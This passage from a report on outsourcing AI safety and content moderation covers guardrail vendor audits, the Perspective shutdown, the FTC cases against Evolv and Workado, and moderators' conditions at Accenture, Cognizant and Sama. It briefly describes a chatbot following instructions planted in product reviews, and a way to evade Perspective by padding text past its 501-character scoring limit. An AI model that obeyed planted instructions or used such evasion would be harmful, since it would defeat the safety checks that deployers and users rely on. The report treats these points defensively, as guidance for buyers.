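A deployer could have avoided some errors by choosing a better cut-off score. OpenAI's service, for instance, was good at ranking the computer-written texts but sorted only 70% of them correctly at the cut-off the researchers used. Of the five vendors, only Jigsaw gave detailed advice on choosing a cut-off. Google warned customers in its documentation, "You should not depend on the scores for reliability or accuracy." A platform that deleted posts based on those scores would itself have been accountable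 for the mistakes.

### What had changed by 2026

At least three of the five services have been updated, deprecated or scheduled to close. OpenAI released a new moderation model in September 2024, a month after the audit's last queries. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) describes it as more accurate than its predecessor, especially in languages other than English. Microsoft deprecated Azure Content Moderator in February 2024, before the audit began, and offers Azure AI Content Safety in its place. Perspective closes at the end of 2026.

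The 2024 error rates are not a good basis for choosing a product today, but the type of error seems to have outlasted the products. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested OpenAI's new model, three free moderation models, four general models and Perspective on 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs that members of the targeted group sometimes use among themselves with pride or affection. At least five people from the relevant community had judged each post.

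None of the systems reliably agreed with them. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30. A program that called every post friendly would have been right about 59% of the time, because that share of the posts were friendly uses. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation service beat that, and only after Chance and Chang added definitions to the prompt. The moderation service's result is puzzling because Chance and Chang describe the service as returning scores but also report written explanations from it.

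The comparison put the moderation products at a disadvantage, because community members were asked to assume that the post's author belonged to the group, while a product such as WildGuard received only the post. WildGuard flagged every friendly use as harmful. Its developers built it to check requests to chatbots, so a platform that ran it on ordinary posts would be using it for something it wasn't designed to do.

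Deployers can't easily correct this by rewriting the policy. Google's ShieldGemma accepts a written policy, and Chance and Chang added a line saying that reclaimed slurs don't break it. This lowered the average score of the friendly posts by 0.13, but also lowered the hostile posts' average by 0.06. The filter raised fewer false alarms mainly because it had become more lenient overall. Chance and Chang conclude that what happens to such a post depends less on a platform's stated policy than on which vendor it chose. If they are right, a vendor can decide what users may say even on a platform that has written its own rules.

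*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) tested AI detectors on tweets in several languages and found that fully automatic removal would either delete a lot of harmless material or leave much of the hate in place. Even among the 0.5% of tweets with the highest hate scores, an average of 38% were offensive but not hateful. But the detectors ranked tweets well enough to help human moderators decide what to read first.

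The benefit of a detector depends on how many moderators a platform has for each language, so a platform could buy a detector for six languages and get useful protection in only three. In a simulation based on reported staffing, moderation meaningfully reduced people's exposure to hate in English, French and German, while Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese remained effectively unmoderated.

### When the safety service leaks

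In the best-documented recent incidents, the purchased service exposed data about the people it was supposed to help protect. Discord, a messaging platform, paid the contractor 5CA to help with customer support. Some users had sent in photos of their government IDs to appeal decisions about their age. In October 2025, Discord disclosed that an intruder had accessed its support records through a contractor and was trying to extort a ransom.

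Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) says that the intruder may have obtained the identity photographs of about 70,000 users. Other records included names, email addresses, messages to support staff and the last four digits of payment cards. The hackers claimed to have taken more data, according to SecurityWeek, and to have had access for 58 hours, according to Engadget's *The company Discord blamed for its recent breach says it wasn't hacked*. They were attempting extortion, so they had a reason to exaggerate both claims.

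Discord and 5CA disagreed about who was at fault. Discord named 5CA and wrote that "this was not a breach of Discord". In a statement of 14 October quoted by Cyber Daily, 5CA replied that nobody had hacked it, that the incident had happened outside its systems, and that it had never handled government identity documents for this client. It mentioned possible "human error" without explaining further.

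Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as a breach of 5CA. Discord responded by cutting off the contractor's access to Discord's own ticketing system. An intruder with a support worker's login could have read the tickets there without breaking into 5CA's systems. That wouldn't explain the contradiction over the identity documents, since Discord says its vendor used them to review appeals. Outsiders would need the contract and the investigators' findings to resolve the dispute, and companies rarely publish either.

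This makes little difference to users, who had given their documents to Discord and most of whom had probably never heard of 5CA. Discord notified the data protection authorities and emailed the people affected. A year later, Florida's attorney general sued Discord, alleging negligence and deceptive practices over its claims about child safety and age verification (McConvey, 2026, *Florida Attorney General sues Discord, claims messaging site is ‘public nuisance’*). The allegations concern Discord's conduct, but they show that a platform that buys help with age checks can still have to defend those checks in court.

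In February 2026, Fortune (2026) compared the 5CA incident with new scrutiny of Persona, an identity verification company that also worked for Discord. In October, a breach at Double Counter, which provides security tools to the people who run Discord communities, exposed data tied to as many as 28 million accounts, according to Kicevski (2026). That figure isn't comparable with Discord's 70,000, because data tied to an account may be much less sensitive than a photograph of a passport. Double Counter's customers were individual communities, many of them presumably run by volunteers who could not inspect a supplier's security.

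The online shop takes a similar risk if its guardrail runs on a vendor's servers, because customers type addresses, order numbers and sometimes card details into a chatbot. If the shop can't run the guardrail on its own machines, it can remove personal details before sending the text, or require the vendor to delete the text after checking it.

None of these incidents involved a guardrail that missed an attack. That is weak evidence that guardrails rarely miss, because companies may not disclose the misses. Companies in many countries must tell people when their personal data leaks, but a shop whose guardrail let through the planted kettle review would usually have no such duty unless the attack also exposed personal data. It would also have good commercial reasons to keep quiet.

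### When a service ends

A vendor can also harm its customers by discontinuing a product. Jigsaw launched Perspective, a free service for spotting abusive comments, in 2017. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and its users included the *New York Times* and Vox Media. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says the service will stop after 31 December 2026 because AI has advanced and there is less demand for a separate tool. Jigsaw accepted requests for new or increased use only until February 2026 and offers no direct help moving to another service.

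That cut-off came about a month after the announcement, according to Moderation API, a company that sells an alternative. If so, existing users had roughly eleven months' notice. This is reasonable for a free product, and a large publisher could replace the service in that time, but small forums have fewer options. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a discussion among users and staff of the forum software Discourse, one person wrote that they had no other tool for toxic comments. Another noticed the shutdown only while switching off the Perspective plug-in. The advice was to use a general language model instead.

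A forum that switches from Perspective to another service can't assume that a score of 0.9 means the same thing on both. If it hid every comment scoring above 0.9, it needs a collection of its own past comments, each with a human decision, to find the closest equivalent threshold on the new service. A forum that let Perspective make the decisions may have no such collection.

#### Changes without notice

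Perspective's users had depended on Jigsaw's decisions long before the shutdown. Hartmann, who led the 2024 audit, examined this dependence with Tonneau and others in *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026). They found 241 papers that used or studied the service, and they describe how Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers or a full list of changes. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts in 2023, about 10,000 had changed from toxic to harmless and 232 had changed the other way, reducing the number of toxic prompts by 49%. On a platform with similar text and a fixed cut-off, the service would have stopped flagging about half of what it used to flag.

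Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit its published documentation didn't mention. Someone who knew this could have written a polite opening of that length and put anything after it without affecting the score.

The same paper contains some of the strongest evidence that a safety product can shape what counts as safe. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that was likely to make people leave a discussion. AI developers, including Google and Cohere, used Perspective or a related process to remove toxic text from their training data. Researchers then used Perspective to measure how toxic the resulting models were. If Perspective wrongly treated a dialect as abusive, developers removed examples of that dialect, and the measurements couldn't reveal the mistake. This influence didn't depend on sales. Perspective was free,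 quick and already common in published research, so researchers who wanted comparable results had a reason to use it too.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that researchers can still check old results. They also asked Jigsaw to release the models themselves. The archive is of little use to forums, which need scores for new comments.

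#### Gentler endings

Other vendors have given customers more time. Microsoft will retire Azure Content Moderator on 15 March 2027, three years after deprecating it, and already sells a successor. Amazon Web Services (AWS) launched a classifier for unsafe prompts in November 2023. *Amazon Comprehend launches new trust and safety features* (2023) presented it as a way for customers to apply guardrails. AWS closed the classifier to new customers on 30 April 2026. Accounts that had used it in the previous 12 months keep their access, according to AWS's *Amazon Comprehend feature availability change*. AWS (2026) also closed its batch image moderation feature to new customers and promised to keep supporting existing users.

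A classifier that still runs but is no longer sold to new customers may get less attention from its vendor as attackers invent new methods, and customers who don't test it won't see its detection rate fall. Larger security companies have also bought start-ups since 2024, and a new owner could improve the guardrail or offer it only in a bundle that a small customer doesn't want. Buyers can protect themselves somewhat by asking for a minimum notice period, warning of changes to the model, and a copy of their own settings and logs. Free filters that run on the deployer's own machines avoid most of this problem because nobody outside can switch them off, but the deployer has to find and install any updates.

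### What regulators ask sellers to prove

The best-known enforcement case over an AI safety product is against Evolv, a Massachusetts company that sold walk-through weapons scanners to more than 800 American schools, which made up half its business. Evolv advertised that its AI would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. In November 2024, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, accused Evolv of making these claims without adequate support.

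The FTC based its case against Evolv largely on what had happened in schools. In October 2022, an Evolv scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. School officials made the scanner more sensitive, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%. When Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting for all its customers in 2023, it told them the scanners would still miss some knives, raise more false alarms and perhaps need more staff. It also advised schools to add conveyor belts so staff could divert harmless items by hand, which made the system more like the metal detectors it was supposed to improve on.

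The schools had bought a product whose advertised qualities conflicted, much as increasing a guardrail's detection rate tends to increase its false alarms. The complaint suggests that no single setting made all the claims true, though each might have been true at some setting.

Under the proposed settlement, Evolv must not misrepresent its detection rate, its false alarms, its test results or how its scanner compares with metal detectors. Some schools could cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023, which mattered because Evolv generally tied customers to multi-year deals. The announced terms don't include a fine. Evolv did not admit wrongdoing, according to the BBC, whose earlier investigations had found the company's claims to be false. The settlement came two years after the stabbing, so a customer who waited for the regulator would have relied on the scanner in the meantime.

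Another FTC case is closer to guardrails because the product classified text. In April 2025, the agency acted against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general text, little better than chance, because its model was suited only to academic writing. The settlement requires Workado to have competent and reliable evidence for any claim about how well its detectors work.

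The Evolv and Workado cases are only analogies for a guardrail vendor, but the reasoning carries over fairly easily. A seller needs evidence that matches the use it advertises. A high score on jailbreaks typed into a chatbot wouldn't support a promise to stop instructions hidden in reviews, and no test could support a promise to stop every attack.

### Why successes are harder to find

Public evidence over-represents failures, because the news covers a stabbing or a leak but not a week in which a filter worked. Openness can also make a product look worse than its rivals. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues point out that Perspective's faults are so well documented partly because Jigsaw published training data and tests of its own model's biases. They warn against concluding that it was worse than closed products that nobody can inspect. Perspective outperformed academic hate speech models in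 tests on real-world data, but still performed poorly.

A vendor would struggle to prove its guardrail's value from its logs. The logs record how many messages the guardrail blocked, but some of those were harmless, and the chatbot would have refused some of the others anyway. The online shop could get a better estimate by replaying a sample of blocked messages on a test copy of its chatbot with the guardrail off. If 200 blocked messages produced six harmful answers, the guardrail was preventing about three harmful answers per 100 blocked messages. Vendors could run the same test for consenting customers and publish the totals.

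Successes in abuse monitoring are easier to confirm, because a platform has to remove something others could see. In July 2018, the security company FireEye told Facebook about Liberty Front Press, a network of pages and accounts that posed as independent news outlets. Facebook linked the network to Iranian state media and took it down the following month. Twitter and Google also removed related accounts.

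FireEye found an operation that spread across several platforms, which is difficult for a team that sees only one of them. The case doesn't show how often paid monitoring works, because it began with a tip and nobody knows how many similar networks FireEye missed. Facebook also did much of the investigating. It had records that FireEye couldn't see, including internet addresses and the names of the people who managed each page, and investigators who knew how to use them.

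## Case histories of outsourced content moderation

Facebook's own employees traced Liberty Front Press, but many of the people who reviewed Facebook users' posts worked for other companies. Large platforms paid outside firms for human moderators long before anyone sold guardrails for chatbots.

### How the work moved outside

Sarah Roberts, an American information scholar, began studying moderators in 2010, when few people knew the job existed. Her book *Behind the Screen* (2019) draws on interviews with moderators in the US and the Philippines. At a large Silicon Valley firm she calls MegaTech, moderators worked on site but on temporary contracts, without employees' status or benefits. Interviews like these are better evidence of how the job works than of how common each complaint is.

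In 2007 Facebook agreed with New York's attorney general to remove pornographic posts within 24 hours of a user flagging them. The volume soon overwhelmed its staff, so managers looked for software and outside firms to do the work. Former employees told the New York Times that outsourcing cost less than hiring, brought tax and regulatory benefits, and let Facebook grow or shrink quickly in places where it had no office or lacked speakers of the language. The Irish Times republished the newspaper's 2021 investigation as *The silent partner cleaning up Facebook for $500m a year*.

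Facebook greatly expanded its moderation workforce after 2016, as critics blamed it for violent and exploitative posts. *The Trauma Floor* (Newton, 2019) reports that the company had 4,500 moderators in May 2017 and about 15,000 by the end of 2018. Facebook said contractors let it review posts around the clock, in more than 50 languages and at more than 20 sites. Contractors were also much cheaper. A moderator in Arizona earned $28,800 a year, while the median Facebook employee received $240,000 in salary, bonuses and shares. Many Facebook employees were engineers, so this gap overstates the savings per moderator.

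Technology companies commonly used contractors for work that was unglamorous or outside their main business, according to Axios' *Facebook's contractor mill under the microscope* (2019). Moderation was unglamorous, but it is doubtful that it was outside Facebook's main business, since few people would use a social network full of graphic violence.

### Accenture's $500 million client

Accenture, a consulting firm, won an accounting contract with Facebook in 2010 and was moderating posts by 2012. Facebook sent employees to Manila and Warsaw to train the first few dozen moderators in its rules and software. Accenture supplied about 300 workers in 2015 and about 3,000 in 2016. By 2021 it employed more than a third of Facebook's 15,000 moderators, and its contracts with Facebook, which also covered other services, were worth at least $500 million a year.

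Facebook's business was a small fraction of Accenture's revenue, but executives valued it as a way into Silicon Valley. Accenture later won moderation contracts from YouTube, Twitter and Pinterest, according to the extract in Everest Group's *The Silent Partner Cleaning up Facebook for $500 Million a Year*. TaskUs, a smaller contractor, depended on Facebook for a third of its business, or about $150 million a year. A supplier that depends so heavily on one client can't easily tell it that a target is unreasonable.

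Two Accenture chief executives considered leaving content moderation, which the company could have afforded to do. Pierre Nanterme questioned the ethics of the work in 2017. Julie Sweet ordered a review in 2019, after moderators had reported depression, anxiety and paranoia. She kept the existing contracts but restricted the taking on of new moderation clients. In December 2019 Accenture began giving moderators a two-page warning that the job could harm their mental health, and in October 2020 it listed moderation as a risk to the company in its annual report.

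Meanwhile, American moderators had sued Facebook. The first claimant, who worked for the contractor Pro Unlimited, said in 2018 that the job had left her with post-traumatic stress disorder. Two Accenture workers later joined the suit. Facebook argued that it wasn't liable because other firms employed the moderators. The judge ruled against it, and in May 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million. The settlement ended the case without a trial, so no court decided how far the work had caused the claimants' illnesses.

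### Cognizant walks away

Cognizant, another services company, ran moderation sites for Facebook in Phoenix, with about 1,000 moderators, and in Tampa, with about 800. Casey Newton, a reporter for the technology site The Verge, interviewed a dozen current and former Phoenix employees. They described panic attacks, drug use at work and colleagues who had started to believe the conspiracy theories they were reviewing. His second report, in June 2019, covered Tampa, where moderators described filthy offices and mistreatment by managers.

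A dozen volunteers are not a representative sample of 1,000 workers, and Facebook said their stories didn't reflect most contractors' daily experience. It invited Newton to Phoenix, where five workers told him they felt safe and supported. Their boss was sitting beside them, so their accounts are weak evidence too. One of the five said most of the posts he saw were mild, but a few terrible ones could still do lasting harm.

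In October 2019 Cognizant announced on an earnings call that it was leaving the content moderation business, without naming Facebook, Google or any other client (Newton, 2019). It expected to lose at least $240 million in revenue and cut 6,000 jobs. Facebook said that the Phoenix and Tampa sites would close after 1 March 2020 (The Verge, 2019). Press coverage had helped to end one supplier's involvement, but Facebook still needed the posts reviewed and could use other suppliers. The moderators who had complained about their conditions were among those who stood to lose their jobs.

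### What 92% accuracy meant

Facebook told its contractors to put "accuracy" above everything else. At Cognizant's Phoenix site, a moderator spent less than 30 seconds on each post, reviewed up to 400 a day and made about 1,500 decisions a week. Facebook picked 50 or 60 of these decisions at random. A second Cognizant employee, who earned a dollar an hour more, reviewed them, and Facebook's own staff then checked some of that employee's decisions. The target was 95% agreement. Cognizant usually scored in the high 80s or low 90s, and stood at about 92% in early 2019.

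That sample was large enough to give a steady average for a whole site but tiny for a single moderator. Three errors in 50 posts gave a score of 94%, below the target. If errors occurred at random, a moderator whose true accuracy was 95% would have had a 46% chance of missing the target in a week with 50 audited posts. A moderator with a true accuracy of 97% would have missed the target about one week in five, and one with a true accuracy of 92% would have met it about one week in five. Moderators who fell below 95% risked dismissal, and some threatened the auditors who had marked them down.

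The score also measured whether moderators and auditors agreed, not whether they were right. One moderator pointed out that Cognizant got credit even if he and the auditor both allowed an obvious sale of heroin. But a moderator who rightly removed a post lost the point for choosing the wrong reason. The 92% could therefore be higher or lower than the share of posts that Cognizant handled properly.

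The figure also doesn't show how many harmful posts got through, because a single accuracy score combines missed harmful posts with harmless posts wrongly removed.

Facebook could set a stricter accuracy target without making moderation more accurate. The target at the Tampa site was 98%, according to SiliconANGLE's *Facebook content moderators describe the total depravity of their jobs* (2019), and Creative Loafing Tampa Bay reported that the site regularly missed it. Accenture's moderators could lose their jobs if they made mistakes more than 5% of the time.

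#### Distance from the people who wrote the rules

Some moderation errors started with how Facebook issued its rules. It made official policy changes every other Wednesday and gave further guidance almost daily, often through an internal feed that didn't show posts in chronological order. After the 2017 Las Vegas shooting, managers told moderators to remove a video and, a few hours later, to leave it up. Six current and former employees said they had made mistakes because an outdated instruction appeared at the top of the feed.

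Moderators had trouble getting such problems fixed. Everyone Newton asked said that Cognizant's managers discouraged sending questions to Facebook, apparently for fear of annoying the client. When the written rules didn't cover images of erotic choking, a Cognizant team leader made up a test based on whether the fingers pressed into the skin. An Accenture moderator in Austin said that workers who contacted Facebook directly risked a reprimand, which made Facebook slower to learn about problems. Facebook said that anyone reviewing posts could raise concerns.

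The contract thus rewarded the vendor for following the rules but gave it little reason to report a bad one, as the theory of incomplete contracts predicts. An in-house moderator might also have hesitated to report a bad rule for fear of annoying a manager, but wouldn't have had to go through another company's account team.

Moderators in Phoenix signed agreements not to discuss their work or even acknowledge that Facebook was a client, and the Tampa agreement ran to 14 pages. Facebook and Cognizant had good reasons to protect users' private information and to keep angry users from finding the moderators. But the secrecy also made it harder for outsiders to check the companies' account of conditions, and most of the public evidence comes from people who broke the agreements.

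### Sama in Nairobi

Sama, a San Francisco company with a large office in Nairobi, began labelling data for Facebook in 2017 and opened a moderation centre there in 2019, according to Tech-ish, a Kenyan technology site. Hellerstein (2023) reports in *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* that Sama handled most of Facebook's moderation for Africa. Sama cut about 200 jobs when the centre closed. Phoenix alone had about five times as many moderators.

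Daniel Motaung, a South African moderator at Sama, lost his job in 2019 after leading more than 100 colleagues in an attempt to organise. In 2022 Time magazine published his account and those of other Sama workers, who described trauma and pay as low as $1.50 an hour, according to MediaWell. Motaung sued Sama and Facebook's parent company, Meta, in May 2022.

In January 2023 Sama announced that it was leaving content moderation and offered affected workers 12 months of mental health support. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Meta said it respected Sama's decision. But Foxglove, a British legal campaign group that supports the claimants, says that Meta meant to move the work to another contractor, Majorel, and that the sacked moderators were effectively blacklisted there. More than 180 of them sued in March.

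Meta argued that it couldn't face trial in Kenya because it had no registered company there and didn't employ the moderators. Kenyan judges disagreed, and one called Meta the moderators' "true employer", partly because they worked in Facebook's software, according to Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*. In September 2024, the Court of Appeal upheld the courts' right to hear both cases.

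The moderators have gained little from these rulings so far. In June 2023 a court ordered Sama to keep paying them and Meta to provide psychological care. Mediation then failed, and in December 2023 a judge declined to hold Meta in contempt. The following spring, a former moderator wrote in Tech Policy Press that he and his colleagues were still waiting for their pay.

| Claimants | Filed | Main complaint | Latest step |
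|---|---|---|---|
| US moderators against Facebook | 2018 | Psychological harm | $52 million settlement, May 2020 |
| Daniel Motaung against Meta and Sama | May 2022 | Trafficking, poor conditions and union-busting | Ruling postponed, 12 February 2026 |
| Abrham Meareg, Fisseha Tekle and the Katiba Institute against Meta | December 2022 | Amplifying hatred during Ethiopia's civil war | Hearing on new evidence due 12 November 2026 |
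| More than 180 moderators against Meta, Sama and others | March 2023 | Unfair dismissal and blacklisting | Ruling postponed, 12 February 2026 |

*Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry From Petitioners* (allAfrica, 2026) reports that the judge postponed the two moderators' rulings without giving a new date. According to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, another 30 former moderators have since brought or joined litigation over Sama, claiming 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings from Sama and Meta.

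The claimants in the Ethiopian case say Facebook's failures endangered them or their families. Abrham Meareg's father, a chemistry professor, was shot dead in November 2021, three weeks after Facebook posts inciting people against him began to appear. The claimants want Meta to hire enough moderators with the right languages and to set up a $1.6 billion fund for victims. (AP gives the same sum for the sacked moderators' claim, so one of the reports may have confused the two cases.) *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) reports that the High Court accepted the case in April 2025 because Facebook had a review centre in Nairobi when the claimants filed it. Meta had hired a contractor to run that centre, and the contractor's presence helped bring Meta before a Kenyan court.

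#### The end of Sama

After leaving moderation, Sama concentrated on labelling data for AI systems, and Meta remained a client. According to the AI Incident Database, workers said in February 2026 that the data included recordings from Meta's smart glasses that showed people naked, having sex or using the toilet, some of them unaware that anyone was filming. Meta paused the work and then ended the contract. On 16 April, Sama gave notice that it would cut 1,108 Nairobi jobs, Capital FM reported in *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026).

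By November, Sama was winding down and selling its assets, which it blamed on lawsuits (Perrigo, 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*). Losing so large a contract must also have hurt the company. Because the moderators may now recover little from Sama even if they win, Meta's own liability matters more to them. The Oversight Lab, a human rights group, wants compensation for the workers, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*). Gathimba argues that Kenya's government has effectively sided with Meta because it wants the jobs.

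### The people who trained ChatGPT's filter

From November 2021, Sama's workers in Nairobi also read passages describing sexual abuse, violence and other harms, and labelled each by type. OpenAI used the labels to train an early AI guardrail, a classifier that could keep such material out of ChatGPT's training data and answers. Some of the workers reported lasting trauma.

Time reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had signed three contracts with Sama, together worth about $200,000, and that around three dozen people did the work. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, while the workers took home between $1.32 and $2. Sama also paid for offices, managers and counselling out of the difference, so not all of it was profit. BigDATAwire summarised the finding by saying that workers were paid less than $2 an hour to build ChatGPT's content filter.

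Sama ended its work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early. It had also begun collecting images for OpenAI, some of which were illegal to possess in the US. Sama told Time that OpenAI had added instructions about illegal categories after the project began. OpenAI replied that it had never wanted such images and blamed a miscommunication. The two companies had understood the request differently, even though the contract was small and OpenAI had technical expertise. In July 2023, former workers asked Kenya's parliament to investigate.

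The OpenAI contract differs from Facebook's in how far a worker's mistake can spread, which matters a great deal for guardrails. A Facebook moderator's mistake usually affected one post, while a labeller's mistake becomes part of the training data. If several labellers make the same mistake, the classifier will repeat it across the conversations it checks. Customers using the finished filter would have no way to see where the labellers disagreed.

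### Barrett's case for ending outsourcing

Paul Barrett, of New York University's Stern business school, made the best-known case against outsourcing moderation in *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (2020). He argued that moderation is central to a social network, and that outsourcing it marginalised moderators and let executives treat the workers' problems as someone else's. He linked this neglect to bad moderation decisions as well as bad working conditions. Mark Zuckerberg had written in 2018 that Facebook's reviewers were wrong in more than one case in ten. Barrett calculated that, with about three million items to review a day, this meant some 300,000 mistakes daily.

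Barrett wanted platforms to employ moderators directly, double their number, put a senior executive in charge of moderation, expand it in countries at risk of violence, and provide moderators with proper medical care. He also called for research into the job's health risks, more fact-checking, and narrowly drawn regulation.

The platforms kept contractors mainly because they needed moderators who between them spoke dozens of languages, cover day and night, and sometimes thousands of extra people quickly. The first two needs explain why Facebook required offices in many countries, but Facebook could have staffed them with its own employees. The need to hire quickly is a better argument for contractors. Accenture multiplied its Facebook workforce by ten in about a year, and few companies could recruit and train staff that fast without outside help.

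Cost is harder to defend as a reason. At the Arizona wage, 15,000 moderators would have cost $432 million a year. Doubling their pay would have taken less than 2% of Facebook's profits at its late-2018 rate. This estimate overstates the wage bill, since many moderators lived in poorer countries, but it leaves out the offices and managers Facebook would also have had to provide.

None of the largest platforms adopted Barrett's central recommendation. Facebook reported 15,000 moderators in both 2019 and 2021, so it had not doubled their number either. Meta expanded fact-checking for a time, but in January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that he would end the programme in the US. Mental health support improved somewhat. The $52 million settlement required better access to counselling and tools that let moderators mute or blur videos, but Facebook had agreed to it a month before Barrett's report appeared.

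Regulators acted on part of what he wanted. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish how many moderators they have for each official EU language and the error rates of their automated systems. But a platform can comply while outsourcing all of its moderators, and the language rule doesn't cover Amharic or Swahili.

It is also uncertain how much direct employment would have improved decisions. No platform seems to have published a comparison of employees and contractors reviewing the same posts under the same rules. Employees would still have had 30 seconds to review each post and a rulebook that changed every day. Barrett's proposal has a stronger basis as a way to improve poor working conditions and reduce the barriers between moderators and the people writing the rules.

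### Software takes over

Platforms are now replacing contractors with software, which is not what Barrett intended. Meta said in March 2026 that it would rely less on outside vendors to enforce its rules as newer AI systems took on tasks such as repetitive reviews of graphic material. WeeTracker's *How Losing One Client Suddenly Collapsed 1000+ Jobs In Kenya’s AI Hub* describes the same trend across the industry, along with shorter contracts and thinner margins for suppliers. It presents Sama's 1,108 job losses as part of these changes, although the dispute over the smart glasses explains them more directly.

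TikTok's cuts show that AI doesn't always replace contractors before employees. In August 2025 the company told staff that hundreds of trust and safety jobs in the UK were at risk, the BBC reported. It planned to use more AI and move some of the remaining work to other European offices and outside firms. In Berlin, where TikTok also planned to shift the work of about 150 employees to AI and outside firms, the union ver.di had called a strike in July.

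The British Communication Workers Union accused TikTok of putting profit before the safety of workers and users. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, pressed the company for evidence that users would be as safe after the cuts. TikTok said that automated systems already accounted for more than 85% of the posts it removed for breaking its rules.

That figure isn't an answer to Onwurah's question. Suppose users post 100 harmful videos, software removes 51 and human moderators remove nine. Software has made 85% of the removals, but 40 harmful videos remain. If TikTok dismissed all the moderators and changed nothing else, software's share would rise to 100%, but 49 harmful videos would remain. A better test would be to have people check a random sample of everything on the platform before and after the change.

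When the pandemic sent moderators home in 2020, YouTube let software remove more videos without human review. YouTube took down about 11 million videos in three months, roughly twice the usual number. Users who appealed succeeded about half the time, up from about a quarter, and YouTube brought back more human review. Today's models are far better at interpreting language and images, so the episode is poor evidence of how they would perform, but it is better evidence that platforms need some people who can judge the software's decisions.

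Employers can also misjudge how soon software will be ready to replace staff. Meta considered cutting some of its own teams by up to 60% in 2026, but cancelled a second round of layoffs when its AI agents did less than it had hoped, according to *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026).

Moderators' unions also object that platforms hide whom they depend on. The African Content Moderators Union and the Swiss non-profit Personaldata.io mapped the flow of work from 39 African countries, through subcontractors mostly based elsewhere, to clients such as Meta and OpenAI, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Replacing moderators with AI doesn't necessarily shorten these chains, because companies still need people to label examples and check the software's mistakes.

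### What carries over to AI safety vendors

A guardrail removes the main problem in these cases, the harm to people who read violent messages, because software does the reading. It also handles surges and night shifts at little extra cost, so two of the platforms' three reasons for outsourcing labour don't apply. The third, language, still does, because a vendor with Portuguese-speaking analysts can offer the online shop expertise that it would struggle to build itself.

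Guardrails are also easier to test than moderators. The Phoenix moderators Newton described saw different posts and disagreed with one another, and Facebook could audit only a few of each moderator's decisions. A deployer can run 10,000 messages through a guardrail overnight, then run the same messages through a competitor's. Companies that rely on a vendor's accuracy score instead are giving up the chance to make this comparison, which Facebook never had with human moderators.

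But as in Phoenix, that score may mainly reflect agreement, here with the vendor's own labels. The shop can avoid this by first having its own staff label a few hundred messages, including some that the staff disagree about.

Vendors will also keep filling gaps in their customers' rules. A Cognizant team leader invented a rule about choking because nobody had told him what Facebook wanted, and a guardrail's default settings fill such gaps less visibly. If a shop has never decided whether its chatbot should discuss a recalled kettle that caught fire, the vendor's category for dangerous products will determine whether the chatbot can.

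Red teaming resembles content moderation because it still depends on people. Testers may have to read sexual material about children or instructions for violence, so it would be sensible to give them the counselling and warnings that moderators fought for. However, skilled testers are scarce, so they can refuse bad terms more easily than a Nairobi moderator whose right to stay in Kenya depended on the job.

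A red team's client should make sure that the testers can reach the people who build the system. If a tester finds that a shop's chatbot follows instructions planted in reviews, but the contract covers only offensive language, an account manager may leave the finding out to avoid annoying the client. A weekly call between the testers and the shop's engineers would take little time.

The Kenyan rulings suggest that outsourcing may not remove legal responsibility. They concern employment and human rights, not liability for guardrail failures. Still, the judge who called Meta the true employer looked beyond the contract and considered who controlled the work. A deployer that chooses its guardrail's settings and decides what happens to flagged messages could similarly find it hard to shift all responsibility to the vendor.

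## What outsourcing did to companies' own safety teams

A deployer that keeps some responsibility after hiring a vendor needs staff who can judge whether the vendor is doing its job. Critics of outsourcing predict that buyers gradually lose those staff. Platforms have outsourced content moderation for long enough to provide some evidence. But many also cut their safety staff for other reasons, especially in 2022 and 2023, so cuts an owner made to save money can easily be mistaken for an effect of outsourcing.

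### What would count as weakening

A company's in-house capacity is the staff, knowledge and tools it can use to find, judge and fix safety problems itself. Outsiders could notice a decline if the company employed fewer specialists, covered fewer languages or took longer to answer users' reports. They would have more trouble noticing a loss of knowledge about how abuse works, for instance if the only investigator who followed a fraud ring resigned. Losing the ability to judge a vendor is the hardest loss to detect, and it is the risk described in the theory of absorptive capacity.

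Slower replies to users are better evidence than a lower headcount that a safety team has weakened, because a platform that replaces 50 moderators with good software may become safer.

If a company buys a lot of safety work and has a weak safety team, outsourcing may have weakened the team, or the company may have bought help because the team was already weak. Something else, such as pressure to cut costs, may also have both shrunk the team and pushed the company towards cheaper suppliers. The order of events helps to separate these explanations. If outsourcing is the cause, purchases should rise before teams decline, and the decline should be greatest at the companies that buy the most. If cost pressure is the cause, contractors may well lose their jobs at the same time as employees.

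The available figures are much cruder than those a good study would produce. Such a study would follow companies that outsourced at different dates, give their safety teams the same difficult cases before and after outsourcing, and compare the results with those of teams at companies that hadn't yet outsourced.

### Twitter before and after the takeover

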